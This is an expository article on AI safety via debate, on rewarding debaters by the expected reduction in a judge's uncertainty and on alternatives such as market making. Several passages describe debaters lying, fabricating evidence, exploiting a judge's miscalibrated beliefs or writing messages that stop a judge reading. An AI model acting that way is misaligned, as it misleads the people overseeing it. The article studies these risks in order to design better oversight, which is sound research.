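# Expected reduction in judge uncertainty as a reward for AI debaters

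## AI debate and the measurement of a judge's uncertainty

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue about a question before a judge, either a person or another model, whose response determines each debater's reward in training. Most work so far rewards the debater who wins. A different rule would reward each contribution (a single argument, piece of evidence or question put to the judge) by how much it is expected to reduce the judge's uncertainty. The statistics behind this rule are old, and researchers already use the same quantity to decide which experiments are worth running. The rule is hard to apply to debate because nobody can observe the judge's beliefs directly, and the judge may become more certain without becoming better informed.

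### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method. In the simplest version, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge reviews the whole debate and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each learns to maximise its own probability of winning. Debate is mainly used for training, and afterwards the system can give its answer without debating.

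"AI safety via debate" uses a running example about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's first answer might have forgotten about the passport and felt sure of Bali, and one who stopped after Alice's objection might have felt sure of Alaska. So the debate should continue until one side no longer believes it can change the judge's mind, and resigns.

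The expectation that debate will favour the truth rests on an empirical claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a debater who lies faces an opponent with every incentive to expose the lie, and honesty becomes the winning strategy. Heckett (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, similarly argues that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments. Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory. With two perfect debaters, a judge limited to short computations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE (roughly, everything a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory). This is believed to be far more than the judge could settle by checking a single debater's answer.

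The only machine experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, committed to different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six randomly chosen pixels. When the debaters, one honest and one lying, chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time.

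The suggested instructions tell a human judge to choose the debater who gave "the most true, useful information", without mentioning persuasiveness. This is close to asking who informed the judge best. But the reward depends only on who wins, so a debater who taught the judge a great deal and narrowly lost gets the same reward as if it had said nothing useful. Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge give Alice any score between −1 and 1 and Bob the negative of it, because a debater who is losing a win-or-lose game has reason to gamble, for example by misleading the judge. They also suggest asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, to see whether the debate is settling down. A reward for reducing uncertainty would need these interim opinions, but the 2018 proposal uses them only as a diagnostic.

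### Questions without an answer key

Winning is still the debaters' usual goal. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the instructions make winning the debaters' primary objective and forbid them to concede, which is stricter than the original game, where both sides could argue for the same answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the debaters read a story that the judge cannot see in full and have to defend the wrong answer half the time. This training improved the judge's accuracy, though it could easily have only made the debaters better at lying.

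Researchers can detect a rise in the judge's accuracy because the questions have known answers. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses questions from a reading-comprehension test, distinguishes a debater's win rate, which is how often the judge picks its side, from the judge's accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the right side. Only accuracy requires an answer key. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the judge assesses mathematical solutions, makes the answer key part of the rules, since Alice wins if her original answer is correct and her opponent Bob wins if it isn't.

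Moral questions have no answer key. Suppose a judge hears a debate about whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive and picks a winner. There is no correct answer on record to check the verdict against, so the training process may be unable to distinguish a debater who clarified the issue from one who exploited the judge's prejudices. Irving and colleagues note that someone could believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in photographs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where argument might not move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They propose choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased and testing whether a longer debate changes the bias.

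Recent results on questions with known answers do little to settle whether debate helps with moral questions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied code and logic problems and found that debate improved the judge's labels only when the critic was better at spotting correct answers than the judge working alone. They warn against assuming that the result carries over to fuzzier domains. It isn't even clear how one would check their condition on a moral question, because that requires scoring the critic against correct answers.

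The judge's uncertainty can be computed without an answer key, which is the main reason to base a reward on it. This is also a reason to distrust the reward, because the calculation gives the same result whether the judge is becoming more confident in a true answer or a false one.

### Credence, entropy and divergence

A judge's *credence* in a claim is the probability that he or she gives it. Some debate experiments already collect these numbers: the judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) report probabilities, so that they can express low confidence when a debate has taught them little. The credence a judge holds before a contribution is the *prior*, and the credence after it is the *posterior*. Bayes' rule connects the two. If $h$ is a possible answer to the question at issue and $y$ is what the judge learns, then

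$$p(h \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid h)\,p(h)}{p(y)}.$$

The likelihood $p(y \mid h)$ is the probability the judge would have given to learning $y$ if $h$ were the right answer. The denominator $p(y)$ is the probability the judge gave to learning $y$, whichever answer is right.

In the lobster example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a judge has credence 0.5 that boiling a lobster alive is wrong. A debater offers to report what a study of injured lobsters found. The judge thinks the study would show signs of pain with probability 0.9 if boiling is wrong and 0.1 if it is acceptable. By Bayes' rule, the judge's credence rises to 0.9 if the report describes signs of pain and falls to 0.1 if it describes none. The likelihoods the judge assigns to the study's results come from the judge's own view of how pain bears on wrongness, not from a table of frequencies.

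*Entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure of the uncertainty in a probability distribution, turns credences into an amount of uncertainty:

$$H(p) = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h).$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. For a yes-or-no question, a credence of 0.5 has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A credence of 0.9 has an entropy of $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.469$ bits. A credence of 0.1 has the same entropy, because entropy depends only on how sure the judge is, not on which answer the judge favors. In the example, the uncertainty therefore falls by 0.531 bits whatever the study found.

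A second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler *divergence*, measures how far a posterior $p'$ lies from a prior $p$:

$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_h p'(h)\log_2\frac{p'(h)}{p(h)}.$$

It is zero when the judge's credences don't change and positive when they change in either direction. Entropy reduction behaves differently, as the same study shows with a judge who starts with a credence of 0.9 that boiling is wrong.

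| What the study found | Judge's probability of this result | Posterior credence | Entropy before minus after | Divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of pain | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.374 bits | 0.096 bits |
| No signs of pain | 0.18 | 0.500 | −0.531 bits | 0.737 bits |
| Average, weighted by probability | | 0.900 | 0.211 bits | 0.211 bits |

The unexpected result leaves this judge less certain than before. Its realised entropy reduction, the fall in entropy that one actual contribution produces, is therefore negative, even though the judge has arguably learned more from it than from the expected result. The two averages in the bottom row still agree, as they always do for a judge who follows Bayes' rule. *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* (Frankel and Kamenica, 2019) describes entropy and divergence as "coupled" because, averaged over all the results a piece of news might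 have, the divergence between old and new beliefs equals the fall in entropy.

### Lindley's measure

The average in that bottom row is the *expected information gain*. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it as a way of comparing experiments before anyone runs them, for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge about the world and no decision hangs on the outcome. (A decision calls for a different yardstick, the value of information.) For a contribution $c$ with possible results $y$, the formula is

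$$\mathrm{EIG}(c) = H(p) - \sum_y p(y \mid c)\,H\big(p(\cdot \mid y, c)\big),$$

that is, the entropy now minus the entropy the judge can expect to have afterwards. Choosing the experiment with the highest value is the core of what statisticians call Bayesian experimental design. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, report applications from psychology to physics, and describe expected information gain as the most common objective in the field and typically the best-performing one.

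In a debate, the experiment is the debater's contribution, and the result is what the judge learns from hearing it. Reporting the study is expected to reduce the first lobster judge's uncertainty by 0.531 bits, and that of the second, who was nearly convinced already, by 0.211. Someone must first choose the *target question*, and uncertainty is then measured over its possible answers. The choice matters because the same study might tell the judge a lot about lobsters' nerves and little about ethics. Rainforth and colleagues point out that the method works for almost any quantity of interest, so the choice is left entirely to whoever sets it up.

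The measure also suits a debate because the expected gains from successive contributions, each calculated given the earlier ones, add up to the expected gain from the whole series, provided the judge updates all the relevant beliefs after each contribution. A debater gets no reward for repeating a point the judge has fully absorbed.

Two theorems about Bayesian judges make the measure well behaved. The first is that the expected posterior equals the prior. The possible posteriors, each weighted by the judge's probability of reaching it, sum to the original credence. In the table, 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9. A judge who expected to be more convinced after the next argument ought to be more convinced already, so the judge cannot expect any contribution to shift its credence toward one side on average.

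Although a Bayesian judge's possible posteriors average out to the prior, their average entropy can be lower than the prior's. Plotted against credence, entropy forms a dome that peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, and the average height of several points on a dome is never greater than the dome's height at their average position. Expected information gain is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when no possible result would change the judge's credences. Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019) builds statistical tests on the same relationship. A Bayesian whose beliefs move must on average become more certain, so someone whose opinion keeps swinging widely around the middle without becoming more certain is probably not updating as Bayes' rule requires.

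*A Note About Negative Information* (Gureckis, 2021) discusses Lindley's proof that information is never negative on average, along with his remark that a single surprising result can leave an observer less sure than before. The proof uses the observer's own prior to compute the average. If that prior fits the world badly, Gureckis notes, data can raise uncertainty even on average. He describes a colleague's simulations in which the prior was so far off that every data point was surprising at first. This matters in a debate because the debaters may well know the evidence before they offer it, while the judge's expectations about it may be poor.

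No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on expected information gain itself, so the case for doing so rests on this mathematics and on evidence from related settings. There are four main views on what to reward. The first is to reward a contribution for the reduction in uncertainty expected from it, averaged over its possible results. The second is to reward how far the judge's credences actually moved. The third is to reward only learning that improves a decision, since a judge can become much surer of something that makes no difference to what anyone should do. The fourth is to keep rewarding the debater who wins, on the grounds that an opponent rewarded for exposing mistakes is the judge's best protection.

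## The case for rewarding the expected reduction in uncertainty

Suppose a judge has credence 0.6 that eating farmed shrimp is wrong. One debater proposes finding out whether shrimp feel pain. The judge thinks both answers equally likely, and would move to 0.9 if shrimp do feel pain and to 0.3 if they don't. Another debater proposes finding out whether shrimp farms routinely use forced labour. The judge gives this a credence of only 0.1, but would move to 0.96 on learning that it was true and slip to 0.56 on learning that it was false. (All of these numbers are made up.)

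Each proposal is a *crux*, a sub-question whose answer would change the judge's view of the main question. The judge starts with 0.971 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gains are

$$\text{pain: } 0.971 - (0.5 \times 0.469 + 0.5 \times 0.881) = 0.296 \text{ bits},$$

$$\text{forced labour: } 0.971 - (0.1 \times 0.242 + 0.9 \times 0.990) = 0.056 \text{ bits}.$$

| Answer to the crux | Judge's probability | Posterior credence | Fall in entropy | Divergence from the prior |
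|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrimp feel pain | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.502 bits | 0.326 bits |
| Shrimp don't feel pain | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.090 bits | 0.265 bits |
| Farms use forced labour | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.729 bits | 0.518 bits |
| Farms don't use forced labour | 0.9 | 0.56 | −0.019 bits | 0.005 bits |

Evidence of forced labour would reduce the judge's uncertainty more than any other result in the table. But that result is unlikely, and the likely answer would leave the judge almost as uncertain as before. The expected reduction in uncertainty from asking about pain is about five times as large as from asking about forced labour.

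The debater who asks about pain receives 0.296 bits regardless of its side or the answer. If a debater defending shrimp farming were rewarded only for winning, it would have reason to ask the question only if it expected the answer to help its case. Under the new reward, it can raise even the point most likely to defeat its case without being penalized. The reward can also be given before biologists agree on whether shrimp feel pain, which could take decades.

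### A prosecutor paid for information

The best formal support for this incentive argument is an economic model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), in which a prosecutor wants convictions and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start with a credence of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as whom to subpoena or which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the results. With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always uncovers the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants.

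The prosecutor does better with a vaguer investigation. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation clears 40 of the 70 innocent people and points to guilt for the other 60, half of whom are guilty. When the investigation points to guilt, the judge's credence in guilt is 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60 people, despite knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

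The judge's uncertainty starts at 0.881 bits. Afterwards it is zero for the 40 cleared defendants and one bit for the other 60, an average of 0.6 bits. The prosecutor has therefore removed 0.281 bits on average, less than a third of the initial uncertainty, and in most trials the judge ends up less certain than before. If the prosecutor were rewarded for the expected fall in entropy instead, the best choice would be the investigation that always uncovers the truth, which would remove all 0.881 bits.

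This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that full disclosure is the best policy whenever the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs, meaning that spreading the possible posteriors further apart never lowers the average payoff. Entropy is concave in those beliefs, so the fall in entropy is convex. A debater rewarded for the expected fall in entropy therefore does best by revealing everything it can, whatever the judge's prior.

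The theorem relies on strong assumptions about both parties, though. The judge has to follow Bayes' rule, start from the same prior as the debater, and know which investigation the debater chose. Judges who ignore how a debater selected its arguments break the last condition. The debater has to stick to the investigation it chose and report the result. For prosecutors, Kamenica and Gentzkow justify this by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. They also show that the outcome stays the same if the prosecutor can hide results but not fake them, provided that the judge knows which investigation took place and can treat silence with suspicion. But a language model in a debate can write anything, including fake results.

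The best reason to reward the expected reduction and not the realised one is probably that it removes an incentive to lie. Suppose the debater itself reports whether shrimp feel pain, and the judge believes it. Reporting pain lowers the judge's entropy by 0.502 bits and reporting no pain lowers it by 0.090, so a debater rewarded for the realised reduction should report pain every time. Rewarding the expected reduction, 0.296 bits, removes that incentive because the amount is fixed before anyone looks for the answer. It doesn't give the debater a reason to be truthful either, so somebody else has to find out the answer.

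The prosecutor in the example also faces no defence lawyer. Paying for information works better than paying for convictions when one side controls the evidence, but we can't infer from the example whether it also works better than a contest between two advocates.

### Arguments that have already been made

Debaters mostly make arguments rather than propose ways to find something out. For example, a debater might argue that the judge already objects to hurting crabs for a trivial pleasure and can't name any difference between crabs and shrimp that matters. Suppose this moves the judge's credence from 0.6 to 0.7. Expected information gain is an average over possible results, but here there was only one argument and one reaction, so it isn't defined until someone specifies a range of possible results.

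Rewarding the realised fall in entropy instead, which here is 0.090 bits, would teach debaters to agree with judges. If a good argument that eating shrimp is acceptable moves this judge from 0.6 to 0.5, entropy rises by 0.029 bits and the debater is penalised. Such an argument gets a positive reward only if it moves the judge below 0.4, whereas any argument that strengthens the judge's existing opinion is rewarded, however small the shift.

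There are three ways to restore the missing average. The first is to reward only questions and tests, whose answers are not yet known. The second is to average over the other things the debater might have said. The third is to have a model predict how the judge will react.

### Paying only for questions and tests

Rewarding the expected reduction in uncertainty is the simplest option, because the calculation needs only three numbers from the judge: a credence in the main claim, a credence in the crux, and a credence in the main claim if the crux is true. These determine the judge's credence in the main claim if the crux is false. For example, suppose the crux is that shrimp feel pain, and the judge reports 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. The judge's credence in the main claim if shrimp don't feel pain must then be 0.3, because the two cases are equally likely and have to average 0.6.

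*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest measurement of this kind so far. The team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three *superforecasters*, generalists with an unusually good record of prediction. In about an hour, each interviewee named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would considerably change their estimate. Interviewees knew they would get $1,000 if one of the most valuable questions came from their interview, which is a small version of the proposed reward.

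The team turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight skilled forecasters spent about a minute on each, and later about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. They gave the probability $P(c)$ that the event in question would happen and the probability $P(U \mid c)$ of extinction if it did. The measure in Appendix 4 is the expected divergence,

$$P(c)\,D\big(P(U \mid c)\,\|\,P(U)\big) + P(\neg c)\,D\big(P(U \mid \neg c)\,\|\,P(U)\big).$$

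McCaslin and colleagues call this "value of information", though it involves no decision. For a coherent forecaster, it equals the expected information gain. They divide it by the entropy of the forecaster's prior, which is its maximum possible value. A score of 5% therefore means that the forecaster expects the answer to remove 5% of their uncertainty. On this scale, the shrimp-pain question scores 30% and the forced-labour question 6%. A footnote in the same appendix wrongly equates the divergence for a positive answer with the fall in entropy for that answer. The table above shows that they differ (0.326 bits against 0.502 when shrimp feel pain), but the mistake is harmless because the formula uses only the average.

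The team compared 13 interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two sets were equally informative. Among later-dated questions the difference was elevenfold, but it wasn't statistically significant. The top interview question was whether AI systems would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would fail to respond effectively. It scored 6.34%, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

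The ninefold figure probably overstates the advantage of the interview questions. The popular questions weren't written to be informative about extinction, while most of the interview questions in the comparison had already passed a filter based partly on scores from the same eight forecasters. Eight forecasters is also a very small sample. Every question gave at least one respondent little or no information, and a single very favourable response raised the question that came second. The interviewers also noticed that people tended to propose dramatic, improbable events, much like the discovery of forced labour in the shrimp example. This supports weighting the score by probability, since otherwise these proposals look better than they are.

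A more basic limitation is that the forecasters only predicted how they would change their minds. Nobody has yet checked those predictions, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. The forecasters' probabilities may also be unstable. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven forecasters who took part in a later survey roughly quadrupled their probability of extinction, one of them from 1% to 4.2%. They may have been reacting to events, or thinking through scenarios may itself have changed their minds. If thinking through scenarios did change their minds, then asking a judge about cruxes would alter the prior that the calculation starts from.

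The wording of a crux can matter as much as its subject. When a reader asked why the experts thought an AI "warning shot" would make extinction more likely, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a differently worded warning shot had lowered the estimated risk of extinction in a related project with many of the same people.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares one author, measured actual changes in belief, though in a market rather than a person. Eight language models were given 293 questions from the betting site Polymarket and asked for one crux per question that would be settled within a set period of up to 30 days. Another model then determined when and how each crux had been settled. The score was the divergence between the average market price in the 24 hours before the crux was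 settled and the average in the 24 hours after.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random and 0.129 for picking the best moment with hindsight. So the models had some ability to find cruxes, but not much. Scores rose with general ability (a correlation of 0.90 across the eight models). The cruxes also seem to have been useful, since when Dai and colleagues gave other forecasting models the outcomes of Claude's cruxes, those models' average squared error on the main questions fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

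Small differences in wording had large effects here too. On the question of whether thieves would return jewels stolen from the Louvre, a crux about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect scored 0.135 bits. A nearly identical crux that also required formal charges scored 0.002, because the charges came four days after the arrests, by which time traders had already reacted.

Dai and colleagues also explain that they can't grade an individual crux because they lack some of the numbers they would need. Market prices show what traders believe after the answer that actually came, but not what they would have believed after the other answer, or how likely they had thought each answer was. They therefore grade only a model's average over many cruxes. In a debate, one can ask the judge for the missing numbers, which is useful only if the judge's answers are reliable.

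If debaters could earn a reward for any question, the best crux would be the main question itself. Asking "Is eating farmed shrimp wrong?" has an expected gain of the full 0.971 bits, since a definite answer would remove all the judge's doubt. The rule therefore has to require that somebody can find out the answer. Dai and colleagues give zero to a crux that their resolver can't settle. The drawback is that in ethics, this requirement would admit the question of whether shrimp respond to painkillers and exclude the question of whether pain matters equally in every species, even if the judge's doubts are mostly about the second question. It would also exclude the argument about crabs.

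### Averaging over what the debater might have said

A Bayesian judge treats hearing an argument as evidence. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) measures an argument's strength by its likelihood ratio, the probability of hearing the argument if the claim is true divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false. For the shrimp judge, evidence of pain has a probability of 0.75 if eating shrimp is wrong and 0.125 if it isn't, a ratio of 6. An argument that a debater would be just as likely to make if the claim were false has a ratio of 1, and a Bayesian judge should ignore it however good it sounds.

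*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail* applies the same idea to debate.

This 2025 paper treats everything the debaters say as a signal $M$ that reaches a Bayesian judge who already has some information $X_0$. It measures what the debate adds as the mutual information $I(Y; M \mid X_0)$ between the signal and the right answer $Y$, also called the expected information gain. The paper uses this quantity to analyse when debate helps, not as a reward.

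Running the same AI debater fifty times from the same point and recording the judge's credence after each run wouldn't give quite the right average. An honest debater that knows shrimp feel pain will report it all fifty times, but the average also needs to include what the debater would have said if shrimp didn't feel pain. Averaging over many different questions comes closer, because the facts differ from one question to the next. Reinforcement learning already does this, since it adjusts a model according to its average reward over many debates.

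So in training, the realised reduction might be able to replace the expected one, but only if the judge has an accurate idea of how the debater behaves. Otherwise, the debater can exploit the judge's mistake. The debater who always reports pain, for example, earns 0.502 bits every time, although the judge expected the report to be worth 0.296. Checking whether judges' posteriors average out to their priors over many questions could reveal this kind of exploitation. Dai and colleagues ran this check on market prices and found almost perfect agreement, but a human judge might not do as well against a debater trained to exploit them.

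Computing the average is also expensive. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, describes the standard method, nested Monte Carlo. One draws a possible state of the world from the prior and simulates a result. To work out how much that result would teach, one also needs its overall probability, which usually takes a second round of sampling inside the first. *BoxingGym* (2025), a benchmark that scores the experiments language models design, uses the formula

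$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\frac{p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,0}, c)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y_n \mid \theta_{n,m}, c)},$$

where each $\theta$ is a possible state of the world and each $y_n$ a simulated result of contribution $c$. The work grows with $N \times M$, as *A Multi-fidelity Estimator of the Expected Information Gain* (2025) points out, so a hundred samples at each level means ten thousand likelihood calculations for a single contribution.

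The estimate is also biased, because it takes the logarithm of a noisy average. With $N$ outer samples and $M$ inner samples for each, the bias is proportional to $1/M$ and the random error to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Halving both therefore takes eight times the work, while halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times. *Median randomized quasi-Monte Carlo for nested integration* (2026) describes a multilevel method that reduces the eight to about four by varying the number of inner samples.

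A debate might avoid the inner round, because a judge or a judge model (an AI model that stands in for a human judge) can report a posterior directly after each imagined speech. It is harder to know how probable each speech was. The BoxingGym paper notes that expected information gain assumes a correct model of the possible results, an assumption that is generally false in practice. The benchmark gets around this by generating its data from the same models it uses for scoring, but no such generator exists for arguments about shrimp.

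The closest training experiment to this proposal is *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost* (2026), in which models debate mathematics problems and a model earns a bonus when its response makes its peers' next answers more accurate. The paper describes the bonus as an observable proxy for a model's influence on its peers' knowledge, and says that it doesn't compute mutual information directly. The bonus doesn't depend on a judge's entropy, and it requires known correct answers, so it couldn't be used on a moral question.

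### Forecasting the judge's reaction

The remaining option is to have a model predict what the judge would think after each possible contribution and calculate the score from the predictions. The model can be quite simple. Robinson (2021), in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*, uses an argument framework, a diagram with arrows from each argument to the arguments it attacks. An argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if other arguments defeat all its attackers. Robinson attaches probabilities to the arguments and arrows, which gives each argument a probability of standing. The value of a new argument is the change it makes to these probabilities.

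In one of Robinson's examples, $a_1$ attacks $a_2$, $a_2$ attacks both $a_3$ and $a_4$, and $a_4$ attacks $a_3$. The aim is for $a_3$ to stand and $a_4$ to fall. At first $a_3$ stands with probability 0.4118 and $a_4$ with probability 0.7790. Someone then adds a new argument that attacks $a_4$ and has a 0.9 chance of succeeding. The probability for $a_3$ rises to 0.5328 and the probability for $a_4$ drops to 0.0779, so the new argument is worth

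$$(0.5328 - 0.4118) + (0.7790 - 0.0779) = 0.8221.$$

This score measures progress towards a conclusion chosen in advance, which is what a lawyer would want. Robinson also defines scores based on entropy and on divergence, and applies the divergence score to a real case. In 2020, men who were either pirates or local police boarded the tanker *Aegean II* off Somalia. New evidence against the police explanation scores 0.1126, and new evidence against a media report supporting that explanation scores 0.0291 (in natural-log units). An analyst could use these scores to decide what to investigate next.

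Robinson deliberately avoids entropy, arguing that it favours evidence that makes the leading hypothesis more certain and so encourages confirmation bias. This is a good objection to the realised fall in entropy, and the earlier example of the judge at 0.6 shows the same problem. It doesn't apply to the expected fall, which equals the expected divergence and so gives full credit to evidence that might overturn the leading hypothesis. But Robinson's functions score an argument whose content is already fixed, so there are no other results to average over, and the choice between the fall in entropy and the divergence matters. The framework also depends on who draws the arrows and picks the probabilities, and Robinson picked the probabilities for the tanker example arbitrarily.

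A language model could replace the diagram, but the evidence so far suggests that one shouldn't simply ask it what will matter. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the cruxes, or factual questions on which their own forecasts would disagree. They then generated many forecasts for 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events, compared them in pairs to find the real cruxes, and measured the overlap with the models' predictions. The predictions overlapped with the real cruxes less than a random shuffle of the same cruxes would have, even though, for the basketball games, the models had read all the scouting reports the forecasts relied on. Extracting the cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better but still missed many of them.

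Reber and colleagues tested whether models could predict variation in their own reasoning, not a judge's reaction to an argument, so their result doesn't directly apply here. Still, it suggests that a judge model should read each possible argument and report a credence, many times, instead of predicting which arguments would change its mind. This would take more time and compute, and it would still measure only the judge model's uncertainty. To find out whether a human judge's uncertainty falls by a similar amount, human judges would have to report their credences before and after hearing the same arguments.

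## The case for paying for actual changes of mind

If a judge reports a credence before and after an argument, the debater's reward can depend on how far the credence moved. This doesn't require a forecast of what else the debater might have said, so it works for arguments already made, such as the comparison between shrimp and crabs. It also rewards an argument that makes a confident judge less sure, whereas a reward based on the realised fall in entropy penalises it. But it gives the debater a reason to move the credence in any way it can, even if the changes later cancel out.

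### Buying the truth from a liar

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, proposed the idea for human experts in a blog post called "How to buy a truth from a liar". You want the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether open borders would destroy America. An expert has plenty of evidence, and you can verify that each piece is genuine, but you can't tell what the expert is leaving out. The expert could probably make a case for either answer by choosing what to show you. You can't pay extra for the truth, because you don't know what it is. Grace suggests paying a fee every time you change your mind within a set period.

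She argues that an expert who wants as much money as possible will leave you with the conclusion that the full evidence supports, even if you haven't seen all of it. If the expert stopped while you held a conclusion that the full evidence would overturn, they would miss the chance to show you the rest and collect another fee for changing your mind once more. It doesn't matter how often you changed your mind along the way. However, the fees must outweigh whatever the expert would gain by misleading you.

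Grace thinks the scheme only needs you to have some chance of changing your mind when you see all the evidence, because that gives the expert a reason to show it to you. Whether your final belief is correct still depends on how well you weigh the evidence.

You could also cheat by changing your mind and refusing to admit it. Grace suggests tying your stated belief to an action or a bet, so that you lose something by denying that you changed your mind. Such cheating is less of a problem in AI training, because the reward doesn't come from the judge.

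Grace says that the scheme seems to work even for "ought" questions, and that the expert doesn't need to understand or share the judge's values. If the question is whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive, the expert only has to find out what would change the judge's mind. One judge might respond to studies of pain, and another to facts about other ways to kill the lobster. But the "correct conclusion" is then whatever this judge would conclude with all the evidence, and more evidence may not help a judge who cares about the wrong things.

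Much depends on the assumption that the judge can verify evidence. Without it, a debater could earn a far larger reward by inventing a report of forced labour on shrimp farms than by truthfully reporting none. The judge can ask for documents to check a claim like that, but there are none to show that shrimp matter morally as much as crabs, so the best available check on such an argument is usually another argument.

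### A market in the judge's final opinion

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, turned a similar idea into a way of training AI models. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, describes two models and a human judge. One model, $M$, predicts what the judge will eventually think, and the other, $Adv$, is rewarded for changing that prediction. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure is:

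1. $M$ reads the question and gives a probability $p_t$ that the judge will end up answering yes.
2. $Adv$, which can consult $M$, writes an argument intended to move this probability as far as possible in either direction.
3. $M$ reads the argument and makes a new prediction, $p_{t+1}$.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a limit.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, $p^*$.

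Each model learns to make its own loss as small as possible at every step:

$$L_M = -p^*\log p_t - (1-p^*)\log(1-p_t), \qquad L_{Adv} = -\,|p_{t+1}-p_t|.$$

Suppose $M$ first gives a probability of 0.7 that the judge will think boiling lobsters is wrong. $Adv$ makes an argument, $M$ lowers its prediction to 0.4, and $Adv$ gets a reward of 0.3. If the judge settles on 0.35, $M$'s loss is 1.31 bits for the first prediction and 0.94 for the second, and the lowest possible loss is 0.93. $M$ would have had a lower loss if it had anticipated the argument and predicted close to 0.35 from the start.

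Hubinger compares $M$ to someone who sets prices in a betting market and $Adv$ to a trader who can influence the event that people are betting on. If a share that pays $1 for a "yes" costs 50 cents, and the trader has an argument that will raise the probability of "yes" to 0.75, the trader can buy first and argue afterwards. The training aims for a price that no trader can profitably move, which should already reflect every argument anyone could make. After training, people discard $Adv$ and ask $M$ for the judge's eventual opinion.

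Market making bases the reward on a prediction of the judge's final view, while Grace's scheme bases it on the judge's reaction at the time. Tricks should therefore earn less reward under market making. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives an example in the comments under the post. A judge wants to know the sum of 100 numbers, and $Adv$ says it picked two at random, 20 and 30, which suggests a total of about 2,500. In fact these are among the largest numbers, and the true total is about 1,000. A judge might believe $Adv$ at first. Hubinger replies that if some later argument would expose the trick, $M$ should learn that the trick makes no difference to the judge's final view. Its prediction would then not change, and $Adv$ would earn nothing. To help expose lies, he would also let later versions of $Adv$ question and inspect the earlier version that made a claim.

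This protection only works if a good rebuttal exists and the judge hears it. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the judge hears every counterargument. One commenter also imagines a message that persuades the judge and makes the judge stop reading. $M$'s prediction would then be perfectly stable, but only because nothing written afterwards could change the judge's mind.

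Moral and political questions are also difficult because a person might need a very long time to reach a stable view. Another commenter gives the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea, a question that centuries of argument haven't settled. Hubinger would train $M$ only on debates that ran until its predictions converged, but he says he can't tell what $M$ would do with a question that takes longer than any in its training data. It might predict the judge's view after some fixed number of arguments, and that view could be little more than the judge's starting prejudices.

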